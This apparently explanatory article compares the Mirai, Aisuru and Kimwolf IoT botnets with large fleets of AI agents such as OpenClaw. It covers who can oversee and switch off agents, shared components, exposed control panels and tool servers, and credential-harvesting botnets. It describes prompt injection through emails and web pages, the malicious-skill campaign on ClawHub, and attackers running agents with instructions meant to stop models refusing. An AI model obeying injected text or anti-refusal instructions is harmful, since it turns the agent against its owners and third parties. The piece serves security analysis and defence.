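# What IoT Botnets Teach About Securing Large Fleets of AI Agents

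## What are an IoT botnet and a fleet of AI agents?

An Internet of Things (IoT) botnet is a large group of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, that an intruder has taken over and controls together. A fleet of AI agents is a large group of programs, each built around a language model, that carry out tasks for people and share a component, whether the model, the surrounding software or the source of updates. The two are comparable because IoT devices also share components. When a maker builds a password or a flaw into a product, every unit has it, and the units end up with people who did not choose it and may not know about it.

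### A camera and a botnet

An IoT device is an everyday object, such as a home security camera, router, video recorder or thermostat, that contains a small computer with a network connection. The program that runs this computer is called firmware. A camera's manufacturer writes the firmware, stores it in the camera's permanent memory at the factory and ships the same version in every unit of that model. The firmware starts when the camera gets power, and it handles the picture, the network connection and the login page where the owner changes settings. Fixing a fault in it requires installing a new version over the old one. Some cameras fetch new versions automatically, but others rely on the owner, who has little reason to update a camera that seems to work.

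The login page needs a password. If the maker sets the same password on every unit, or one that a stranger could guess, that password is a default credential. Anyone who learns a shared password from one camera knows it for all the others.

An intruder who gets into the camera can install a program on it. The picture still appears, so the family notices nothing. The program contacts a command server, a machine the intruder uses to send orders to every device taken over in this way. Together, these devices make up the botnet. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes the typical order, in which the command servers of Mirai, the 2016 botnet that knocked major websites offline, told the infected devices which site to attack next. The devices then all sent traffic to that site at once, until ordinary visitors could no longer reach it. This is a denial-of-service attack, which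 a large number of weak machines can carry out without any powerful ones.

Mirai was also a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next without a person's help. "Worm" describes how the program spreads, while "botnet" refers to who controls the machines afterwards. An intruder can build a botnet without a worm by breaking into devices one at a time, and a worm can spread with nobody controlling it.

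### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, credentials and memory so that it can carry out tasks. The software that connects them is called the agent framework. On its own, a language model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot, for example, open a mailbox.

Suppose a small accounting firm sets up an assistant that reads the office mail, files invoices and runs commands on the office computer. When an invoice arrives by email, the framework combines the email, the firm's standing instructions and any relevant notes from earlier jobs into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to use a tool that saves the attachment in the supplier's folder. The framework runs the tool, logging in where necessary with a credential (a password or key) that the firm has given it, then adds the result to the text and calls the model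 again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The framework then stores notes that may be useful for later jobs, which form the agent's memory. Throughout, the model only produces text, and the framework carries out every action on the mailbox and the disk.

Definitions of an AI agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), requires only a language model that takes multi-step actions on a user's behalf. *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), requires a system to keep its state between interactions, plan several steps, use outside tools to carry them out, and be able to act without a person approving each step. An ordinary chatbot lacks outside tools and lasting state. The accounting firm's assistant meets all four conditions, provided that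 the firm lets it file invoices without being asked.

The framework puts the firm's instructions and a stranger's email into the same stream of text, and the model has to infer from the wording which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. This creates a weakness that a camera does not have. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk to frameworks that take in outside content without properly separating untrusted data from legitimate instructions. It gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a web page and instead follows text hidden in the page. In a chatbot, the result would only be a bad answer. According to Li and colleagues, prompt injection becomes a way to bypass the agent's permissions when the agent has access to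 private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages or act on other services. An office assistant that handles email routinely does all three.

Prompt injection also differs from a camera break-in because an injected email changes no program, whereas the camera's intruder installs one that an investigator can look for. The email's effect may end with the job, but if the framework writes the text into memory, the effect may return in later jobs. Wang and colleagues warn that such an influence can long outlast its original source.

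### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read and change files, use a web browser and run commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to Li and colleagues, it was then called Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and became OpenClaw two days later. Users extend it with "skills", which are plugins written by other people and often shared through a marketplace named ClawHub. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". That foundation, a non-profit with full-time staff, now runs it. By late April more than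 360,000 accounts had starred the project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A star is a bookmark and does not show that anyone installed the software.

### Three kinds of fleet

A fleet is a large number of deployed devices or agents that share a component. Agent fleets differ in who can reach the agents once they are running, which depends on where the framework and the model each run.

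The accounting firm could rent its assistant as a finished service, with one company running both the model and the framework on its own computers. That company can see every agent in the fleet, change all of them in an afternoon and suspend any of them, though how closely it looks depends on its contracts. The firm sees what its account page shows, and can close the account or withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox. A large employer may rent agents from several such companies, each with a separate console, and some products now bring these agents into one list. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a register that shows what each agent is, who owns it and which tools it uses. The register also gives agents from other suppliers, such as Salesforce, Google and Anthropic, their own identities, so the employer can revoke an agent's access much as it would a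 departing employee's. The features vary by platform, and several were still in preview in November 2026.

Or the firm could install OpenClaw on the office computer and pay a model company for each request. The conference organiser AI Engineer notes in its profile of the project that users can connect hosted or local models while the agent's state stays on their own machines. The model company and the firm then each control part of the system. The model company sees the text that the framework sends to it, can replace the model and can refuse to answer. It cannot install a new version of the framework, delete a bad plugin or wipe the agent's memory, because these are all on the firm's computer. The OpenClaw project can publish a corrected version, but somebody at the firm must install it unless the firm has set up automatic updates. Refusing to answer may not stop the agent either. Wang and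 colleagues describe a layer in OpenClaw that lets it choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others according to performance, cost or availability, so an agent that one provider has cut off may switch to another.

In the remaining arrangement, the firm also downloads the model. A model consists of weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to copy. Once the firm has a copy, its requests do not go to the developer, who therefore cannot see or refuse them. The developer also cannot change or recall the copy.

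| Fleet | Who can see the agents | Who can update them | Who can switch them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on a hosted model, run by one company | The company sees all of them; each customer sees its own | The company, for the whole fleet at once | The company, for the whole fleet; each customer, for its own |
| Self-hosted agents that call a hosted model | The owner sees everything; the model company sees only the requests | The model company changes the model; the owner updates the framework and plugins | The owner; the model company can only stop its model from answering |
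| Self-hosted agents on a downloaded model | The owner | The owner | The owner |

The last column doesn't show that an agent's credentials stay valid after its model is stopped. Anyone who has copied the key to the firm's mailbox can keep using it after the assistant is shut down. The mail service that issued the key can cancel it, whichever kind of fleet the agent belongs to. Outsiders therefore have some control even over agents that run on downloaded models, through the accounts and network connections the agents need to be useful.

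The family's camera belongs in the lower half of the table. If its maker runs an update service, the maker still has some control over the device after the sale. If not, the camera is like an agent running on a downloaded model, and its owner has probably forgotten that there is anything to update.

### How many agents are there?

Nobody has a full count of AI agents because nobody sees all three kinds of fleet. The best recent figure comes from Microsoft, which reported on 17 November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. This figure counts entries in company registers for one product. It does not measure how many agents were running on a given day or how many were forgotten after one run, and it excludes agents that people install on their laptops at home.

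Estimates of the number of active agents come mostly from IDC, a market research firm. TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, a Chinese news item of July 2026, gives IDC's worldwide figures as 28.6 million in 2025 and a forecast 79.4 million for 2026. The report behind these figures explains "daily active agents", a measure proposed by the founder of the Chinese company Baidu and meant to count the agents that do real work in a business on a given day. For China alone, TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a figure of 4.95 million for 2026. TechNode's figures almost certainly come from IDC too. A report by IDC and the server maker Inspur, which TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施，2026年中国智能算力规模预计增长87.9%* summarised in the same week, forecasts growth of 151.2% a year for China, and four years of growth at that rate would take 4.95 million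 to 197 million.

Some larger published figures measure something other than active agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, calculates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. It counts an agent as one session running without a break, so these figures estimate capacity. OpenClaw's launch post for its foundation, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, mentions 4.5 million new "claws" every week. That pace would add about 234 million in a year, about three times IDC's forecast for all active agents in the world, so the weekly figure probably reflects downloads, including repeated ones.

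Documentation is thin even for the best-known AI agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which compiles public information on the design and safety features of 30 leading agents, describes the field as inconsistently documented and hard to track.

### What a fleet can share

Two agents can share one component and differ in everything else, so when many agents fail together, it matters which component they shared. There are six layers to consider.

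- Model weights. Every agent on the same version of a model depends on the same numbers, whether a company hosts them or each owner has a copy.
- The framework. A flaw in its code is present in every installation of that version, whichever model the owner has chosen.
- Plugins. These add abilities that the framework lacks. An OpenClaw skill, as Wang and colleagues describe it, contains a description, instructions in ordinary language and supporting files that can include scripts, so it can do harm as text as well as code.
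- Default settings. These are the choices that hold until somebody changes them, such as whether the agent asks before it runs a command and whether strangers can reach it over the internet.
- The credential store, where the framework or a hosting service keeps passwords and keys. Agents share one when a company holds the keys of many customers or employees in one place. Two people who each run OpenClaw at home have the same design of store but not the same store.
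- The update service, the channel through which new versions arrive. Whoever controls it can change every agent that accepts its updates, for better or worse.

If the accounting firm runs OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude and a neighbour runs it on DeepSeek, the two share a framework and perhaps some plugins. A third business that rents a finished assistant built on the same version of Claude shares only the weights with the firm. This distinction mattered in early 2026, when attackers placed malicious skills on ClawHub in a campaign that became known as ClawHavoc. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security at first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that the total later rose to 1,184. The attack came through the shared plugins, so switching to a different model would not have removed a malicious skill that an owner had already installed.

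## How did Mirai and its successors take over so many devices?

The devices Mirai took over all had factory logins, and Mirai carried a short list of these default credentials. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed, reconstructing the botnet's growth from August 2016 to February 2017. The team included researchers at Akamai and Google, which had both defended one of the first victims of its attacks.

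### How the researchers counted

An infected device searched for new victims by trying internet addresses at random, so some of its attempts went to addresses with no device. Merit Network, an American network operator, monitors 4.7 million such addresses. Many other programs also search the internet this way, but researchers could identify Mirai's attempts because its code took a shortcut and put the address it was trying in a field of each message that normally holds a random number. They counted 116.2 billion such messages in the whole data set, where chance alone would have produced about 86.

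Those messages came from 55.4 million internet addresses, about 90 times the most devices Mirai held at once. Internet providers often give a home a new address, so one camera can appear under many addresses in a few months. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted the devices searching at the start of each hour.

The team also set up decoys that looked like vulnerable devices and kept whatever intruders tried to install on them. From these decoys and a public malware archive, they collected 1,028 versions of Mirai. Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the orders that 484 command servers sent it. After removing repeats, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks.

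The evidence is weakest on what the infected devices were. The researchers looked up infected addresses in the results of internet-wide scans and searched the devices' replies for a maker's name or a model. They could identify fewer than a third, partly because Mirai shut off some of the services that would have replied.

### Find, log in, report, enlist

A device that already ran Mirai tried internet addresses until another device answered, then tried a few logins from its list. When one worked, it reported the address and login to a server. A second program then logged in and installed a copy of Mirai suited to that kind of computer. The newly infected device began its own search and waited for orders from a command server.

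Mirai's published code lists 62 pairs of usernames and passwords. (Bursztein, a co-author of the study, gives 64 in his retrospective.) An older botnet family, BASHLITE, used six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's list included most of these and added logins for particular routers and other IoT devices. The program was simple, and Antonakakis and colleagues count this among the reasons for its success, because it let Mirai run on many kinds of hardware. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the login unchanged, so the device could be infected again.

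Most of the devices the team could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among the makers with the most infected devices. On 21 September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infected devices, but before the outbreak they had only about 11% of the devices that offered the kind of remote login Mirai used. The researchers suggest that the affected brands sold well in those countries. If so, a few manufacturers' decisions about passwords largely determined which countries had the most infections.

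### The first twenty hours

Mirai infected about 65,000 devices within 20 hours. According to Bursztein, it doubled in size every 76 minutes in its early hours. The two figures seem consistent, since 16 doublings at that rate would take 20 hours and 16 minutes and turn one infected device into 65,536.

The fit is a coincidence, because Mirai did not start from one device. Early on 1 August 2016, a single machine at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours and then stopped. About 40 minutes later the botnet appeared, with 834 devices starting to scan within the first minute. Most likely, the first machine had collected a list of devices with working logins, and the operator then installed Mirai on them in bulk.

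| Time after the start | Devices actually infected | One device, doubling every 76 minutes | 834 devices, doubling every 76 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 834 | 1 | 834 |
| 10 minutes | 11,000 | 1 | about 900 |
| 20 hours | 64,500 | about 57,000 | about 47 million |

Mirai grew from 11,000 devices to 64,500 between the tenth minute and the twentieth hour, which is about two and a half doublings, or one roughly every eight hours on average. If it had doubled steadily every 76 minutes from its prepared start, it would have had far more devices than it ever did. The 76-minute figure can therefore describe only a short part of the first day, and which part is not given in the study.

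So preparation explains the most alarming part of Mirai's growth, the 11,000 devices infected in ten minutes, which left nobody time to respond. After that, Mirai spread slowly for a worm. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes at first, and Blaster, from 2003, every nine minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the devices' weak processors and slow connections, the small number of logins Mirai tried, and a bottleneck in the program that installed it.

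The population then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices during September. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Passwords alone had taken Mirai to about half its peak size. The peak came just after 26 November, when a new variant began to use a software flaw in home routers. The same variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The study's timeline therefore does not support Bursztein's retrospective, which attributes all 600,000 to default passwords.

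### OVH, Krebs and Dyn

In mid-September 2016, Mirai's operators used the devices to attack OVH, a large French hosting company. OVH reported a peak of one terabit (a trillion bits) per second from 145,000 devices. These figures come from OVH, which took no part in the study, and the rate is well above any the researchers measured.

A few days later the operators attacked Krebs on Security, the blog of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime. The site had faced 269 denial-of-service attacks since 2012. This one reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average, and Akamai stopped protecting the site. Krebs moved it to a Google service. The evidence that Mirai was responsible is strong, since 96.4% of the 12,847 attacking addresses in Akamai's sample matched addresses from which Merit's monitors had recorded searches carrying Mirai's telltale field.

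The attack that made Mirai famous came on 21 October. Dyn, an American company, ran part of the system that turns website names into machine addresses. The attack overloaded Dyn's servers, so many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although nobody had attacked those sites directly. This time a smaller share of the attacking addresses, 71%, matched known Mirai addresses, so other machines may have taken part.

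Antonakakis and colleagues doubt that Dyn was the real target. The outage across much of the web was probably a side effect of a dispute over games. The directory servers under attack handled names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet also attacked Xbox Live and game-hosting companies that day.

The motive for building Mirai also came from gaming. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a history by Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices, traces the botnet to ProTraf Solutions, a small firm that sold protection from denial-of-service attacks to people running Minecraft servers. Its founders, Paras Jha and Josiah White, built the botnet with Dalton Norman to attack rival hosts, so that ProTraf could offer to stop the attacks. The three men also rented it out for attacks, and all later pleaded guilty.

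### What the release of the code did

On 30 September 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai, later identified as one of Mirai's creators, published the botnet's source code on a hacking forum. (Bursztein's text misprints the year as 2017, and Censys dates the release a day later.) Anyone could then edit the list of logins, add a command server and start a separate botnet.

The researchers traced these copies through their command servers. They extracted server names and addresses from the samples they had collected, then linked any that had ever shared a machine or a domain name. This produced 33 separate clusters. The smallest was a single machine, and the largest used 112 domain names. The clusters probably had fewer than 33 owners, because some attacked the same targets. For example, three attacked one Brazilian company's Minecraft servers.

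The motives differed too. One cluster attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company. Daniel Kaye, who ran the cluster, later admitted in court that a competing internet provider had paid him $10,000 to do it. Other targets included an Italian politician's website, two Chinese dissident sites and a Russian cooking blog. This mix makes most sense if customers chose the targets. Bursztein concludes that "booter" services, which sell denial-of-service attacks on demand, ran at least some of the largest clusters.

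These operators all competed for the same devices. Mirai removed rival programs from any device it took over, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 command servers. Few operators did well, and three clusters were far ahead of the others, judging by how often infected devices at one large American provider looked up each cluster's servers.

Someone with the published code and a command server could build one of the largest botnets in the world without improving the code, because the vulnerable devices were still there for whoever reached them first. Of 33 clusters, the one that attacked Dyn drew the most lookups, and the researchers found no sign that its operators had developed the program at all. The operators of another cluster kept adding new passwords, but it ranked only 19th.

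### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024, is descended from Mirai. According to Censys, it infects routers, video recorders and other IoT devices, and its operators keep looking for new flaws in firmware. Cloudflare (2025), a company that shields websites from attacks, estimated Aisuru's size at one to four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. Arelion, which runs part of the internet's backbone, gives a lower figure of more than 500,000 (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*).

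Kimwolf followed in October 2025 and reached devices that Mirai could not (Krebs on Security, 2026). Mirai could infect only devices that were reachable from the open internet. A home router normally blocks incoming connections that nobody inside the home requested, so a camera behind a well-configured router was fairly safe from Mirai.

Kimwolf's operators got past the router through residential proxies. A residential proxy service rents out home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Each household runs a program that passes the traffic along, often without knowing it, because the program came hidden in a free game or on a cheap TV box. The traffic is supposed to go straight back out to the internet, but Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded the security company Synthient, found that some services didn't stop customers from contacting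 other devices in the same home.

Many of those devices had no defence of their own. About two thirds of the infected devices were unofficial Android TV boxes, and digital photo frames were also common. Brundage bought several of the most affected box models and found that nearly all had left the factory with a diagnostic feature switched on, which gives full control of the box without a password.

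Krebs gives the example of a guest who joins a family's Wi-Fi with a phone that carries a hidden proxy program. Kimwolf's operators use the phone to infect the family's TV box and photo frame. Both devices stay infected after the guest leaves, although nobody in the family has installed anything or changed a router setting. An office computer that runs a self-hosted agent usually sits behind the same kind of router, and a compromised phone on the office Wi-Fi would be behind it too.

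Kimwolf also grew faster than Mirai. After one attempt to shut down its command servers, Brundage watched the botnet grow from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. As in Mirai's first ten minutes, it grew quickly because it had a ready supply of devices, which it reached through IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy service that advertised more than 100 million home connections. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module, blocked the route, and denied any connection with Aisuru.

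Who ran which botnet is less clear. In January, Krebs wrote that Aisuru appeared to be the work of a different group from Kimwolf's, and acknowledged that he had wrongly credited Aisuru with some of Kimwolf's early activity. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Aisuru was used to seed Kimwolf, which suggests at least some cooperation. Many attack records list the two together.

Kimwolf's devices are hard to count, as Mirai's were. Synthient estimated just over two million. XLab, a Chinese security company, estimated at least 1.8 million and warned that the 2.7 million addresses it had logged did not each represent a separate device. SecurityWeek reports about 12 million addresses a week. Owners also switch their TV boxes off at night, in different time zones, so the boxes are never all online at once. Merit's method would help little here, because a search inside a home network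 never reaches the empty addresses that Merit watches.

### The largest attacks

In November 2025 the two botnets produced an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, according to Cloudflare data reported by The Hacker News (2026). That is about 50 times as large as the attack on Krebs and 31 times as large as the one on OVH.

OVH's figures work out to roughly 7 megabits per second for each device. If two million devices took part in the 2025 attack, each sent about 16 megabits per second, so traffic per device slightly more than doubled while the number of devices rose about fourteenfold. If only a fraction of them took part, faster home connections explain more of the increase in attack size.

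By March 2026, Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, had infected more than three million devices in total. The U.S. Justice Department gave this figure in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), which announced the seizure of the botnets' command servers. According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf only about 25,000. Besides renting out attacks, Synthient saw Kimwolf's operators selling the use of victims' internet connections and taking payment for installing apps.

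The figures since then are mixed. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second from April to June, more than six times as many as in the previous quarter. For July to September, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251. Cloudflare suggests that the March seizures may explain the fall, but the sixfold rise came in the quarter immediately after them. From July to September, traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai's made up 46.5% of all the data it blocked at the network level. One of these Mirai attacks lasted more than two days.

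Censys reports that Nokia's security team saw the number of endpoints taking part in attacks each day rise from about one million to between eight and nine million after March, as Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. If these endpoints are internet addresses, the number of devices may be much lower.

### What changed in ten years

Censys is right that the pool of targets has grown since 2016, but its claim that the attacks have become no more sophisticated is hard to square with Kimwolf's route into home networks, or with its own description of operators who keep finding new firmware flaws. In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues called random factory passwords only a first step and predicted that attackers would move on to software flaws. Mirai's operators had already begun to do so in November 2016. Even if a maker gives every camera its own password, a flaw in the firmware still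 exposes every unit.

Mirai's creators were already renting out their botnet in 2016, when customers mostly bought attacks on servers. Kimwolf's customers could also buy the use of home internet connections. Krebs reports that infected devices relayed traffic for advertising fraud, account takeover attempts and mass copying of websites.

The products and the way people maintain them have changed much less. Infected devices are still largely routers, cameras and video recorders, and some run web server software that its developers abandoned in 2005. Censys found 117,000 login pages for one type of fibre router exposed to the internet, many still with the default page title. An open login page suggests that nobody has changed the settings since installation, although it doesn't prove that the password is still the default.

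Owners have no more reason to notice an infection than they had in 2016, and Krebs points out that most people who suspected one could not trace it to a particular device. A better password would not fix the problem, because the circuit boards in these TV boxes and photo frames have no login protection. Krebs advises anyone who owns one of the listed TV boxes to take it off the network.

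## What corresponds to a default password in an AI agent?

Kimwolf's operators didn't need a password for most of the TV boxes, because the factory had left a diagnostic feature switched on. Mirai exploited the same mistake with its list of factory logins. In both cases, a manufacturer shipped every unit with the same insecure default, so an intruder who learned of it from one unit could use it on the rest.

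An AI agent can have the equivalent of a default password without having a password. It may be a default setting for who can reach the agent, whether visitors have to log in, which key the product uses or how much the agent may do. A simple test is what happens to an owner who installs the product and changes nothing. A camera with a factory login was open to Mirai as soon as it was reachable from the internet. With agents, the result depends on the product and even on how the owner installed it.

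### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw users manage their agent through a control panel, a web page hosted on the computer that runs the agent. Anyone who opens the page and gets past the login can give the agent orders. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of these panels on the open internet, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks. The researcher could read the agents' credentials for other applications and take full control of the environments the agents ran in.

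Published accounts disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings were to blame. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* (2026), which covers research by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, reports that OpenClaw accepts connections from the whole internet by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that, by default, it accepts them only from the computer it runs on.

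Each is right about one way of installing OpenClaw. According to *Network exposure*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, a copy on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer. A copy in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, listens on every network connection the container has. Whether strangers can reach it then depends on how the owner has set up the server. The documentation describes the program as of autumn 2026, but *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) found the same difference between the two installations when it compared the company's claims with the code from that February.

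The login has changed more. OpenClaw now will not start on an open network without a password or token (a long key that serves as a password), and its setup creates a token for each new copy. Writing for the security company Bitsight, Cruz notes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that owners could run the program without any login until it took the name OpenClaw, and that the login it then required accepted a single letter as the password. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, 78% of the exposed copies still carried one of the two older names.

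So strangers could not reach a copy of OpenClaw that was installed on a laptop and left on its default settings. Thousands of other users were exposed, which Cruz attributes to convenience. They wanted to use their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and set the program to accept outside connections. The program then blocked them from the panel. To get around this, some switched off a check on the visitor's device, and others put a relay program in front of the agent. The relay made every visitor look like the owner sitting at the machine, which could leave the agent with no login at all. Current versions refuse connections from a relay that the owner has not declared.

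Unlike the camera's owners, many of these owners started with a safe default and undid it, often encouraged by online influencers who recommended rented servers. Thousands of people made much the same change, so an intruder still found thousands of similar openings.

### How many OpenClaw agents were exposed?

Published counts for the first quarter of 2026 run from about 21,000 to about 500,000. Most of that range comes from differences in method.

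Censys searched for the title of the control panel's web page on 31 January and found 21,639 copies of the panel. It searched for the two older names, so it would have missed copies that already showed the new one. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies by searching for the title, and its total rose to 40,214 when it also searched for the icon that browsers show beside the title. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that those copies were at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had more than one.

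SecurityScorecard also ran a public dashboard that it updated every 15 minutes. The figure of 135,000 came later in February and probably reflects both new installations and older ones that the scan had not found before. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* gives a higher number, 312,000, but it counts machines on which OpenClaw's usual network port was open. A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens, and other programs can use the same one, so some of those machines may not have been running OpenClaw.

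The 500,000 figure comes from a VentureBeat (2026) interview on 24 March, in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the number in Censys' data and got "almost half a million", about double his figure from a week earlier. VentureBeat does not give the search he used. One week later CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, searched Censys' data for copies that had responded to a recent scan and found 63,070. If both figures were right, seven of every eight exposed agents would have disappeared within a week. Maor's search was much more likely looser, which makes his figure unreliable as a count of exposed agents.

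| Date in 2026 | Count | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control panels with a matching page title |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz | Different copies seen over daily scans of the usual port |
| 9 February (publication) | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Copies identified by title, then by icon |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | Copies identified in continuous scans |
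| 18 February | Over 312,000 | Flare | Machines with the usual port open |
| 24 March | Almost 500,000 | Maor, in VentureBeat | Unknown |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Copies that had responded to a recent scan |

The last row is the newest count of OpenClaw itself, and it is eight months old. CyberDesserts compares it with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as owners closed their panels. Some fall is plausible, but that percentage seems to compare a count of copies with a later count of machines. If the 135,000 copies shared addresses at the same rate as the first 40,214, they used about 96,000 addresses, and the fall was closer to a third.

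An exposed panel may also still be locked. Censys found that most of the copies it could reach asked for a token. About half of the machines in the March count were on cloud services run by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which fits Cruz's account of people renting servers. An assistant on the accounting firm's office computer would normally be behind a router, so it would not appear in any of these counts.

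### Tool servers with an optional login

An agent often reaches databases, files and other services through a tool server, a program that offers a list of actions and carries out the ones the agent requests. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The standard supports logins but does not require them, so a server has no login unless its builder adds one. A server without a login is safe only while nobody outside can reach it.

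SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported in December that Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no access control. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted a broader category, any MCP service its scanner could reach. It found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Censys had only started looking on 24 April, so part of the increase came from finding servers that were already there.

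About 89% of the services in the April count used a version of the standard that supports logins. Even so, 11,379 of the 12,520 listed at least one tool to Censys' scanner without requiring a login. Censys did not try to run any of the tools, and a server that shows its list to anyone may still refuse to act on a request. The lists are still worrying, because Censys classified 1,056 services as offering direct access to databases, and about 90 had a tool whose name suggested it could run commands on the machine. One service appeared to be running on someone's personal laptop.

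Some of these servers are copies of one another. Censys compared the names of their tools and found that 43% had exactly the same set as at least one other server. One family of 319, apparently connected with local government, differed only in the area named in each title. If its builder left out the login once, all 319 probably lack it. Another 48% had a set of tools no other server shared, but those servers follow the same standard, which left the login to each builder.

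### Who uses these openings?

In early July 2026 the Chinese security company QiAnXin XLab found a botnet that prioritizes exposed AI services in its searches. *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) describes how it can break into tool servers as well as older kinds of server software. It then collects keys to cloud accounts, access to AI models and details of any tool servers it finds. XLab concludes that the operator wants these credentials more than the machine itself. A server that runs agents usually holds the keys to other systems, whereas the cameras Mirai infected had little worth stealing apart from their internet connection.

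XLab considers NadMesh to be at an early stage, and its size is uncertain. *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* (Callahan, 2026), which appears to be machine-written, takes some figures from XLab's charts and screenshots. The operator's control page listed 3,811 stolen cloud keys, but it also showed more successful installations in the past day (95,700) than in total (17,700), so its numbers deserve little trust. Tool servers accounted for only 0.78% of the attacks XLab observed, while weak passwords on an old type of remote login accounted for 10.36%. If Callahan read the charts correctly, a botnet built for AI services was still relying far more on Mirai's method than on attacking tool servers.

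The searches also reach ordinary machines. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of records from one small, low-value web server. As the title indicates, strangers had searched it for tool servers and AI assistant credentials. A search is not a break-in, but it means that an exposed server is unlikely to escape notice just because its owner is unimportant.

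Zenity Labs (2026), the research group of a company that secures AI agents, ran decoys between March and May 2026 that looked like unprotected model servers, the machines that answer an agent's requests. Three operators connected their own agents to the decoys and used them as a free model. Two of these operators used automated hacking tools, and one of the two directed its agent at a real French auction site before Zenity blocked the attempt. The third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests.

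These operators did not have to break in, because the decoys answered anyone's requests. On a real server, the owner would have paid for the computing. Using a stranger's server also let the operators avoid the model companies, which might have noticed and refused their requests. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that attackers can use the model on someone else's exposed server to direct an attack.

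People who run hacking agents leave them exposed as well. On 23 November 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 AI hacking frameworks that anyone could reach, up from just under 3,700 the day before. *Media Coverage*, published by Shadowserver, warns that these are not necessarily 4,200 attackers, because only about 80 addresses had sent traffic to Shadowserver's decoys in the preceding two weeks and organisations also use such tools to test their own systems.

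### One key for many agents

The closest match to a factory password was in one of Zenity's decoys, which ran LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different models. LiteLLM accepts any key until its owner sets one, and many owners set the placeholder printed in the instructions. Zenity had deliberately left a placeholder in place, and the operator with the coding agent used it to get in. Software makers can easily prevent this. OpenClaw, for example, will not start if the owner has copied a placeholder from its published examples.

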